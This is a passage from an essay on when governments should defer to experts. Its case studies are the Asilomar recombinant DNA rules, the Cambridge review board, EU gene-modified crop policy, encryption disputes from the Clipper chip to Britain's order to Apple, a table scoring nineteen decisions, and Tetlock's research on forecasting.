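For riskier work the scientists added a biological barrier by using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Two barriers are far stronger than one. A 10-liter culture holds roughly 10 trillion bacteria, so if one in a million escaped, 10 million would get out. If only one in 100 million of those could survive, the standard the US government later set for its safer strains, there would be on average one survivor for every ten such accidents. This assumes that the barriers fail independently.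 The scientists were wary of large volumes because the number of survivors rises with the size of the culture. At the same rates, a 10,000-liter tank would leave about 100.

### How the rules became official and then looser

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for most of the research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar agreement. They bound only scientists it funded, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to comply. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

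Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough specialists in infection, who knew that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, was unlikely to cause an epidemic. The WHO made a similar mistake in 2020, when it relied mainly on infection-control doctors to judge whether COVID-19 was airborne.

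NIH had also not written a procedure for changing the guidelines. They barely changed for two and a half years while officials held hearings, prepared an environmental impact statement and fought two lawsuits. One suit was filed to stop an experiment designed to measure the danger. NIH won, and its scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in mice into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

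Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979, with many exemptions and a procedure for further changes. NIH loosened them twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organizers, wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary, but in February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

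By 1995 scientists had done millions of these experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented hazard to public health. Most researchers were by then working without special rules, which makes this record much stronger evidence than safe results from sealed laboratories alone. Watson was therefore right that the danger was small, though he could not have shown it in 1974. The pause delayed certain experiments by about seven months, a short delay that was worth accepting for the time to think. The frozen guidelines held up far more research, and NIH could have avoided much of that delay by setting a date for revision at the start.

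### What the scientists left off the agenda

In *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025), Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, says that some people remember Asilomar as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless obstacle to research, and some as a self-serving attempt to escape outside control.

There is evidence for the third view. Alexander Capron, a legal scholar who attended, remembers the lawyers warning that if the scientists were careless, less sympathetic people would step in, according to Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). But this fear probably made the laboratory rules stricter.

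Asilomar's choice of subject is harder to defend. GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's remark that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends." Berg and Singer acknowledge that the organizers deliberately left out ethics and law, partly for lack of time and partly because uses in humans, animals and plants still seemed remote. At a session on Asilomar's lessons for AI, Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, argued that putting technical experts at the center also kept out questions about the concentration of farming and private ownership of shared resources (Ford School of Public Policy, *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy*, 2025).

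Most participants in the conference did not know that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the basic technique in 1974. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) writes that Berg was horrified when he learned of it a few weeks before the conference. Cobb thinks the scientists' restraint would have looked like a way of getting rich if the news had come out. The patents eventually earned the universities about $255 million. The biologists were the right people to judge whether bacteria could escape from a laboratory, but they had no special authority on who should own the technique.

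### Nine residents of Cambridge

In the summer of 1976 Harvard was planning a new laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest containment level. The Cambridge city council held two hearings and voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to experiments at that level and above, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

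Many people wanted Sullivan to appoint supporters, opponents and some neutral members. He rejected the idea because he expected it to create antagonism, according to his letter to the council in the records of the City of Cambridge (1976). Mbeki's evenly split AIDS panel later ended with two sets of recommendations. Sullivan chose nine residents, none of whom did laboratory research, though several worked in public health. They included a former mayor, a nurse, a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer and Sheldon Krimsky, who had studied physics and philosophy and taught at Tufts University.

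The board had two months but took about four. By Krimsky's later account, the members met twice a week, visited laboratories and heard more than 75 hours of testimony. They also staged a mock trial, with the board as the jury, in which scientists on each side presented their case and cross-examined the other. Such cross-examination makes it easier for laypeople to apply Goldman's first test, which is to compare the experts' arguments.

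In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Laboratories would have to use the weakened bacteria for all P3 work, train their staff in safety, and give technicians seats on the committees that reviewed experiments. The council made the recommendations law in February. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it, both praised the board. Wald said it had "exercised sober judgement."

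The board wrote that the search for knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks unless informed citizens were willing to accept them. It relied on experts to identify what might go wrong, then decided for the city whether the risk was acceptable. In March 1976, Ford's experts had answered both questions with a single show of hands.

Cambridge is only a partial test of lay judgment, because the board mostly endorsed rules that experts had already written. Those rules were stricter than necessary, as NIH soon concluded, and the board's additions on weakened bacteria were probably unnecessary too. But the restrictions did not drive the research away, and the city later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology.

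### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. Some of the plants made a protein that killed certain insects, and others could survive a weedkiller sprayed over the whole field. That March, British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Many Europeans came to distrust official assurances about food.

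The European Union had approved a few modified crops by late 1998, but it approved no more until 2004. In 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The EU has since adopted those rules, yet European farmers grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain. The EU still imports millions of tons of modified soybeans for animal feed.

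The evidence on eating genetically modified crops is reassuring. In 2010 the European Commission summarized 25 years of research it had funded, by more than 500 independent groups, and concluded that genetic modification is not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. In 2016 a 20-member committee of the US National Academies reviewed more than 900 studies and found no solid evidence that the modified crops on sale were more dangerous to health than other crops. It also compared disease records in North America, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten little. It found no differences in cancer, kidney disease, autism or food allergies that it could link to the crops. The comparison is crude because diets differ in many other ways, but it would probably have revealed a large effect.

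In 2017 Krimsky and the journalist Tim Schwab reported that six of the committee's 20 members had financial interests that its report did not disclose. That weakens the American review taken alone, but the European researchers had public money and reached the same answer, so company funding is unlikely to explain the agreement.

The agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies of modified crops in 2014. On average, the crops raised yields by 22 percent and reduced pesticide use by 37 percent. Insect-resistant crops raised yields by about 25 percent and reduced pesticide use by about 42 percent, while herbicide-tolerant crops raised yields by about 9 percent and did not reduce the quantity of pesticide. Gains were larger in developing countries, where insects destroy more of the harvest. The National Academies found no sign that modified crops had sped up the growth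 of national yields in the United States. Europe's restrictions have therefore probably cost its own farmers less than the 22 percent average suggests, but they may have cost poorer countries more. Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a shortage in 2002, partly because officials feared losing exports to Europe.

Europeans also objected to modified crops for reasons other than safety. Organic farmers did not want modified pollen in their fields, many shoppers wanted to choose for themselves, and critics disliked giving a few companies patents on seeds or thought it wrong to alter living things genetically. These are mostly value judgments, which scientists cannot settle. But for years EU law let a government ban an approved crop only on safety grounds, so governments with other objections had a reason to present them as doubts about safety. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel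 ruled that several national bans lacked a proper scientific basis, because the EU's own committees had already assessed the crops and had not found the risks those governments cited.

A 2015 law let countries ban cultivation for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, and 17 did so in all or most of their territory. This was a better way to override the experts' advice, because voters could see what they were gaining and giving up without having to believe that the food was dangerous.

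### New rules for gene editing

Gene editing can change a plant's DNA at a chosen spot without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such plants fell under the existing rules for genetically modified organisms, as the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026) recounts. Plants bred by the older method of mutating DNA with radiation or chemicals remained exempt, although breeders using that method cannot control which genes change. Berg and Singer had called this kind of distinction scientifically indefensible in 1995.

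On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament approved a regulation on plants made with new genomic techniques. It entered into force on July 16 and will apply two years later (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes two categories. Plants with changes that could also arise naturally or through ordinary breeding count as conventional once verified. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment, authorization and a label. Older modified crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules.

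Organic farmers may not grow plants from either category, although the law treats the first as equivalent to conventional crops. This restriction protects what organic buyers want without requiring lawmakers to claim that the plants are unsafe. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that large seed companies had long lobbied for a system like the new one, and that campaign groups call it deregulation by the back door. The companies' interest is a reason to check the categories independently, but the scientific case for them is decades old.

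### Whether the model suits AI

About 300 people returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. They discussed AI's role in biotechnology, and their doubts about whether the original meeting could be repeated were mostly about biology. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told NPR that only a tiny number of people did the work in 1975. The tools are now so cheap and widespread that he found it hard to imagine such a meeting happening again. This objection is weaker for the most advanced AI, which only a handful of companies can build.

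The companies' financial interests are a bigger obstacle. Berg had written that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, and Quartz contrasted this with AI. Matthew Cobb, a biologist and historian who took part in the anniversary meeting, wrote afterward that the time to debate a technology is before it becomes a business. He thinks it is already too late to restrict AI much until its harms become overwhelming. The history of leaded petrol suggests he is too pessimistic about whether governments can act, but American regulators took 50 years to limit the lead.

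The 2025 meeting produced 27 "entreaties," each of which needed the support of only a tenth of the participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts these requests for other people to act with the 1975 result, when scientists promised to restrict their own work and NIH could turn the promise into rules. NIH also had leverage over the scientists because it funded them. Governments have no such leverage over AI companies, although some of the companies' staff have called for slower development.

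Others have already borrowed the Asilomar name for AI. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference there and published 23 principles for AI. Blue and Hogan argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that this approach limits public engagement and strengthens the industry's control. In April 2026 more than 100 experts, some from AI companies, met there to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The resulting principles, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), came from the conference secretariat, so they do not commit the companies to anything.

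## Encryption: governments against cryptographers

Cryptographers, the specialists who design and break codes, have spent more than thirty years asking governments not to limit their research, whereas the biologists at Asilomar proposed limits on their own. The cryptographers' advice has suited the companies that sell encrypted products. The United States tried to override them in the 1990s and gave up, and Britain is trying now.

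### What guaranteed access requires

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. With end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, only the participants' devices hold the keys. A court can order a messaging company to hand over a suspect's messages, but the company has only scrambled text. Many police forces therefore want exceptional access, a design that guarantees a company or government agency can unscramble messages when the law allows it.

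Most cryptographers object that a stolen key works as well for a thief as for the police. If each organization holding such keys had a 1 percent chance per year of losing them to spies or a corrupt employee, the chance of a loss within ten years would be about 10 percent with one organization. With twenty, which is plausible if many countries demand access, the chance of at least one loss would be about 87 percent, assuming the thefts are independent. The 1 percent figure is invented, but each added key holder raises the risk for every user, including the many whom police will never investigate.

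Exceptional access also conflicts with how many messaging apps protect old messages. They delete each key soon after using it, so that a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Police who want to read old messages need somebody to keep the keys or a copy of the text.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and hurriedly designed an alternative. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government persuaded AT&T to switch to the new design by promising to buy many of the devices, which cost over $1,000 each. The government also had leverage over the rest of the industry, because exporting strong encryption required the same kind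 of license as exporting weapons.

The government announced the new design, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent key, and two government agencies each held one share of that key, which was useless without the other. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, the call's temporary key encrypted with the chip's permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors. Police with legal authority would record the call, read the serial number, and ask the two agencies for their shares. They would then combine the shares to get the chip's permanent key and use it to decrypt the key for the call.

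Splitting the key between two agencies partly addressed the cryptographers' objection, since a thief would have to steal from both. But the permanent key could decrypt any other call made with that chip, including calls the warrant did not cover.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, examined whether people could use the NSA's strong cipher without giving the police access. The NSA had lent him a card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. The receiving chip would not unscramble anything until it had accepted the 128-bit block. But it could check only the checksum, because it did not have the other chip's serial number or permanent key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random block will pass about once in 65,536 tries. A user could have a computer try random blocks until one passed, then send it in place of the real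 one, leaving the police with nothing they could use. CyberWire Dispatch (1994) reported an estimate that this took about 20 minutes.

The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page in June 1994. An AT&T spokesman replied that the flaw affected only the card, which was meant for email and stored files, and not the Clipper phones. He had a point, since few callers would wait 20 minutes for a connection. NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, maintained that the design had met its basic objective. An NSA official said that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler. That was probably true, but it also gave reason to doubt the plan, because Clipper was voluntary and criminals could buy something else.

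The flaw Blaze found let users evade police surveillance but did not expose honest users to spies. It is therefore weak evidence for the cryptographers' main claim, that government access endangers everyone. It is better evidence that such systems are hard to build, since the NSA's designers, working in secret, missed a weakness that one outsider found within a year of the announcement.

### The 1996 report and the end of the policy

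Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for an independent review. The 16-member committee included cryptographers, a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA. Its report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), accepted that encryption would significantly impair some criminal investigations. It still concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, partly because encryption prevents crimes such as the theft of trade secrets. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States and that the government gradually relax its export controls.

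Officials had often said that the public would understand the need for access if it could see the secret evidence. Thirteen of the committee's members had security clearances, and they concluded that classified material was not essential to the debate. A government can give committee members clearances in the same way whenever one side of a dispute relies on secrets.

By 2000 the government had dropped its plans for key escrow, its term for storing keys for the police, and had relaxed the export rules. Blaze thinks the policy would have failed even without his paper. A growing store of keys would have attracted thieves, and Clipper required a special chip when software could encrypt calls at almost no cost. Only AT&T ever made a full product with Clipper.

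### Keys under doormats

In 2014 Apple and Google began encrypting phones so that the companies themselves could not unlock them for the police. FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron soon revived the demand for guaranteed access. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, replied that such access would do more damage than it would have in the 1990s, because hospitals, banks and power grids had come to depend on the same software. They also asked which governments would have access, since if Britain could order a company to open its customers' messages, China could demand the same.

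The paper's 15 authors include several of the field's best-known figures, but their views were far from independent. Eleven of them had written a similar report together in 1997, according to a 2015 CircleID post by one of them, Steven Bellovin. The paper also asked governments to publish a detailed design for others to attack, and the stronger evidence is that no government has produced one that survived such scrutiny. In October 2015 the Obama administration decided not to seek a law requiring access.

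### Salt Typhoon

A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, required American phone companies to provide a simpler kind of guaranteed access. They had to build their networks so that police could carry out court-ordered wiretaps, but they did not have to break encryption that customers applied themselves. Techdirt's *Wyden* describes a letter in which Senator Ron Wyden recalled that the FBI's director had assured Congress in 1994 that the wiretap requirement posed no security risk.

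In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of these companies, and possibly into their wiretap systems. The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records and copied some information that was "subject to U.S. law enforcement requests." If China knew whom the FBI was wiretapping, it would also know which of its spies the FBI had found.

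Salt Typhoon supports the claim that spies will seek out systems built for the police, but not the claim that the 1994 law let them in. Citing the case as proof that the cryptographers were right, as people often do, therefore goes too far. A senior FBI official quoted in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) said the wiretap systems were not necessarily the hackers' way in. At two of the companies, the hackers had been in other parts of the network before they moved to those systems. The networks were also badly protected in general. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report for CISA that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in them and that the agency kept from the public for four years.

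In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders secretly turned on the wiretap functions that Vodafone's Greek network had for police use, and listened to the prime minister and about 100 other people.

The Intercept (2024) reported that after Salt Typhoon, American officials gave the public conflicting advice on the same press call. Jeff Greene of CISA said, "Encryption is your friend." An FBI official recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, meaning the kind that companies can unlock for a court.

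### The case for the police

Most democracies let a judge authorize the police to search a home, open a parcel or bug a car. Those powers have solved murders and stopped terrorist attacks, and few people think homes should be exempt from warrants. End-to-end encryption puts conversations beyond the reach of a warrant, and a company usually makes that choice for its customers without any vote. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Martin (2026) quotes a British government spokesperson as saying that such decisions should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies."

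Governments' argument for access to encrypted messages is strongest when it concerns children. Abusers use private messages to groom them and to trade pictures of the abuse, and the victims are often too young or too frightened to report it. In 2023 the American center that collects reports of online child abuse received about 36 million, most of them from Facebook and Instagram, whose software scanned messages for known images. Britain's National Crime Agency has said that companies' reports contribute to about 800 arrests and the protection of about 1,200 children every month. A company's servers cannot scan messages this way once they are encrypted end to end, and Facebook's owner, Meta, began making such encryption the default on Messenger in December 2023.

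Exceptional access would restore only part of this, because a warrant requires a suspect and many of these reports identify people the police had never heard of. For the reports to continue, a company has to scan everybody's messages, or every phone has to scan its own. Either is a much larger intrusion than unlocking one person's account with a judge's permission.

How often encryption defeats the police is a question of fact, but police figures have been unreliable. The FBI said repeatedly that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had overcounted. The true figure was reportedly between 1,000 and 2,000. Blaze pointed out in 2011 that investigators had encountered encryption in only six of the previous year's 3,194 wiretaps, and that it had never stopped them from getting the evidence. But that was before most people had encrypted apps.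 In 2019, investigators encountered encryption more than 300 times in state wiretaps and could rarely read the messages.

Police can often work around encryption, such as by seizing an unlocked phone or hacking the suspect's device. In 2020 French and Dutch police read millions of messages on EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug gangs, and the operation has led to more than 6,500 arrests. But such operations are expensive, and they are too slow when a detective needs to open a locked phone to find a missing child.

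Cryptographers can judge how much a particular design would expose other users. It is a question of value how much exposure to accept in order to catch more child abusers, and whether any conversation should stay private even when a judge orders access. The cost-loss rule would need both the harm from stolen keys and the harm that access would prevent, and nobody has a good estimate of either. A government could accept everything in *Keys Under Doormats* and still choose access, provided it told voters that their own data would be less safe.

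### Britain's orders to Apple

Britain's government has not made that case openly. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, it can give a company a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with warrants. Keenan and Basri explain in *The Ticker Tape* (2026) that the notice does not itself authorize surveillance and that the company may not reveal it without permission.

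In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Apple had received a British notice covering Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups and photos with keys Apple does not hold. The order reportedly applied to users worldwide. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users that month and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The American government also objected, and in August Tulsi Gabbard, then its director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported that a second notice, covering only British users, followed in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

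On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The government had refused to confirm or deny this, arguing that doing so would damage national security. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), noted that newspapers citing government sources had already reported it. They kept the notice's content secret and have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. As of November 21, new users in Britain still could not turn the setting on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

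The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has long had. This is fair for most customers, because Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud accounts everywhere and introduced Advanced Data Protection only in December 2022. But the notice prevents British users from choosing this safer option, while a careful criminal can still encrypt files before uploading them.

### Companies with something to gain

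Technology companies have a commercial interest in strong encryption. American firms wanted to sell it abroad in the 1990s, and Apple advertises privacy as a reason to buy its phones. A company that cannot read its customers' data also has fewer warrants to answer. By Goldman's test of interests, officials should discount what these companies tell them about encryption, much as their predecessors should have discounted Ethyl's assurances about lead.

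But the cryptographers' case never depended on trusting the companies. AT&T was selling Clipper phones in 1994, so its commercial interest aligned with the government's. Some of its executives could not understand why the laboratory would publish a flaw in the technology, but Blaze's managers supported him. Anyone with the same card could have repeated his search. The 1996 committee also reached conclusions the industry liked, although it included former officials who had good reason to sympathize with the police and the NSA.

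Mike McConnell directed the NSA while it promoted Clipper. In 2015 he and two other former senior security officials wrote that the country would be safer with encryption everywhere and no built-in access for the government. By then all three had moved to the security or defense industry, so they also had an interest in the outcome, but McConnell was rejecting a policy he had once defended.

An interested party's claim may still be true, and officials can ask people with no stake in it to test it, as they could with AI companies' warnings about their own products. The British government's assurance that access to encrypted data can be safe is harder to test, because independent cryptographers are not allowed to see what it has ordered Apple to do.

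## What separates the cases where deference worked from those where it failed

Leaders and officials deferred to experts in ten of the nineteen decisions below and overrode them in the other nine. Each verdict is based on what the decision-makers could have known at the time, so it may not match the outcome. "Disputed" marks verdicts on which informed people still disagree. The American changes to vaccine advice since 2025 and Britain's orders to Apple are too recent to judge.

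| Decision | Choice | What followed | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol back on sale, 1926 | Deferred | Decades of lead exposure | Bad | High |
| Bay of Pigs landing, 1961 | Deferred | Defeat within two days | Bad | High |
| Swine flu vaccination, 1976 | Deferred | No pandemic, about 20 deaths from a side effect | Good to make the vaccine, doubtful to inject everyone | Disputed |
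| Recombinant DNA rules, 1976 | Deferred | No documented harm | Good | High |
| Banks' own risk models, from 1996 | Deferred | Capital ratios did not identify the large banks that later failed | Bad | Medium |
| US derivatives law, 2000 | Deferred | AIG's rescue in 2008 | Probably bad | Disputed |
| Tsunami estimate for Fukushima, 2002–2011 | Deferred | Three meltdowns | Bad | Medium |
| WHO on airborne COVID-19, 2020 | Deferred | Late advice on masks and ventilation | Bad | High |
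| Timing of Britain's lockdown, 2020 | Deferred | Perhaps 23,000 extra deaths | Bad | Medium |
| Sweden's light restrictions, 2020 | Deferred | More deaths than its neighbors at first, far fewer than the EU average by 2022 | Mixed | Disputed |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Overrode | US test in 1952, Soviet test in 1955 | Unclear | Disputed |
| Blockade of Cuba, 1962 | Overrode | Missiles withdrawn without war | Good | High |
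| US limits on lead in petrol, 1973 | Overrode | Children's blood lead fell by about three-quarters | Good | High |
| British budget, 1981 | Overrode | Output recovered, unemployment passed three million | Unclear | Disputed |
| Clipper chip, 1993 | Overrode | Only one company made a full product | Bad | High |
| EU limits on modified crops, since 1998 | Overrode | No known health benefit, some lost harvests | Bad on safety grounds, otherwise a value judgment | Disputed |
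| HIV drugs in South Africa, 1999–2004 | Overrode | Well over 100,000 early deaths | Bad | High |
| Germany's nuclear exit, 2011 | Overrode | More deaths from coal smoke | Probably bad | Disputed |
| Turkish interest rates, 2021–2023 | Overrode | Inflation of 85.5 percent | Bad | High |

Seven of the ten decisions to defer were bad or probably bad, and only one was clearly good. These counts don't measure how often deference fails in general, because most of these decisions are famous for going wrong.

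### Why famous cases mislead

Twice a year, influenza specialists convened by the WHO recommend strains for the next season's vaccines, and health ministries generally follow the advice. Few people outside the field hear about it. Ministers also defer to experts on aircraft parts and drinking water, and when the experts are right, historians have little to write about.

Suppose a government defers to experts 1,000 times and they are wrong 50 times. If half the mistakes become well known, but only one in a hundred of the 950 successes does, people will remember 25 failures and about 10 successes. Deference will seem to fail about 70 percent of the time, when the true rate is 5 percent. The figures are invented, but deference will look worse than it is whenever its failures get much more publicity than its successes.

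Overrides are more memorable than deference because experts complain when a leader rejects their advice, as the 364 economists did in 1981, and a leader whose override succeeds has reason to advertise it. Comparing famous cases therefore probably makes deference look worse than it is. Researchers have a similar bias. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, admit that researchers in Kahneman's tradition generally find errors more interesting than correct performance.

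Studying only famous failures can also make harmless features look like causes. If companies pay for most research on the safety of their products, most failures will involve company-funded research, whether or not the funding contributed to them. A proposed explanation is more convincing if it also accounts for the decisions that went well.

### No single feature explains the results

In five of the seven bad decisions to defer, the experts or the people who supplied their data had a stake in the answer. The lead industry paid for the lead studies, banks estimated the risks that set their own capital, and dealers held most of the data on derivatives. Power company staff sat on the committee that wrote Japan's tsunami method, and the CIA officials who planned the Bay of Pigs landing were also the main judges of the plan. The biologists who wrote the recombinant DNA rules were regulating themselves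 too, but they did it well. They began by stopping some of their own experiments, and advice is easier to believe when it goes against the adviser's interests.

The WHO's infection-control specialists had no financial interest in their advice, but they had too little help from people who studied airborne particles. Agreement is much stronger evidence when several fields reach the same answer by different methods, as virologists, physicians and epidemiologists did on HIV. A mixture of backgrounds doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. The members of Germany's ethics commission came from many fields, yet agreed on a largely mistaken forecast of what would replace the reactors.

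Experts also correct themselves sooner when their mistakes show up quickly. The biologists' rules could loosen within a few years because laboratories kept doing experiments without harming anyone, whereas lead did its damage slowly and in ways that doctors missed. Turkey does not fit this explanation, because Erdoğan had monthly inflation figures and ignored them.

Kennedy began with the blockade because it kept his options open. Reversibility helped less in South Africa, where Mbeki's government could have started handing out nevirapine at any time but could not cure the babies infected while it waited. Before treating a decision as reversible, leaders should check whether its consequences can also be reversed.

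Dissenters of any rank deserve a hearing if they have evidence that others can check. Matt Blaze had such evidence when he attacked the Clipper design. Peter Duesberg's claims about HIV were also checkable, but researchers had found them false. Some good dissenters have little evidence, though. Brooksley Born mostly had questions about derivatives, and she argued in part that regulators lacked the data to answer them.

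The two leaders who did the most harm by overriding experts, Mbeki and Erdoğan, rejected findings of fact. Their cases support a rule that leaders should defer to experts on facts but make the value judgments themselves. But the EPA also overrode the prevailing view on a factual question, whether ordinary exposure to lead was dangerous, and it was right.

No single feature separates all the successes from the failures, but in most of the cases where deference failed, officials could have found a contrary estimate by asking. Japan's seismologists had published one, Yandell Henderson presented one at the US government's conference on leaded petrol, and the general who reviewed the Bay of Pigs plan had one in mind but left it out of his report.

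The two successful overrides also relied on expertise. Kennedy listened to specialists on the Soviet Union, and Clair Patterson had published his work on lead before the EPA acted. Mbeki and Erdoğan chose theories that specialists had already tested and rejected.

### Rejecting the experts' facts or weighing them differently

A leader who closes a reactor against engineers' advice may think an accident is more likely than the engineers do. That is a factual disagreement, and the leader needs evidence that the engineers overlooked or misjudged. Or the leader may accept their estimate but find the risk too high, a judgment engineers cannot refute.

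Five of the nine overrides were mainly about facts: Clipper, lead, HIV, Turkish interest rates and the 1981 budget. Four of these have firm verdicts, three bad and one good. The other four, on the hydrogen bomb, Cuba, Germany's reactors and modified crops, depended more on how much risk to accept or what to value, and three of them are still disputed. This is unsurprising, since people who agree on the facts can still reach different verdicts if their values differ.

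Leaders often blur value judgments and factual questions, as European governments did when they presented other objections to genetically modified crops as doubts about safety. Merkel's decision to phase out nuclear power was mainly a value judgment, but it still depended on a forecast of what would replace it.

Before acting, a leader can write down their own estimate next to the experts'. If the estimates match, the disagreement is about values, and the leader should defend it to the public as such. If they differ, the leader should be able to say what evidence explains the difference.

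### How political experts did when someone kept score

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem by scoring every judgment in a defined set. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this with political forecasts for almost 20 years. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected 82,361 predictions. For each question, the forecasters divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election.

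According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts barely beat a forecaster who gave every outcome a one-third chance, and they did no better in their own specialties than outside them. They clearly beat Berkeley undergraduates but lost to a simple rule that the recent past would continue. They were also overconfident. A review of *Superforecasting*, a later book on Tetlock's research, reports that about 15 percent of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of those they considered certain did not.

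Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted grand theories made better forecasts than those who applied one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, the first group shifted their views by about 59 percent of the amount that Bayesian reasoning required, and the second by 19 percent.

Journalists have often reported that the experts did no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees. Tetlock rejects that reading in a later paper, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). The economist Bryan Caplan has also argued that the test was hard on experts because its questions left out absurd answers, such as growth of a million percent, on which someone who knew nothing would have wasted points.

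The 2023 paper scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Each score was the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scored 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it did not. On which countries would openly become nuclear powers, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On which countries' borders would change, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to mean anything.

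Only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists, so the evidence is modest. But it suggests that political experts can sometimes make accurate long-range forecasts, and that their skill on one question may not carry over to a similar-looking one. The nuclear specialists also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than the other forecasters did, although their profession might have gained from alarm.

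### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein's 2009 paper helps explain why expertise is so uneven. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the professional must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Researchers found that some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests did, using signs they could not at first describe. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public clue to its future. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early-twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he examined patients by feeling their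 tongues and did not wash his hands in between.

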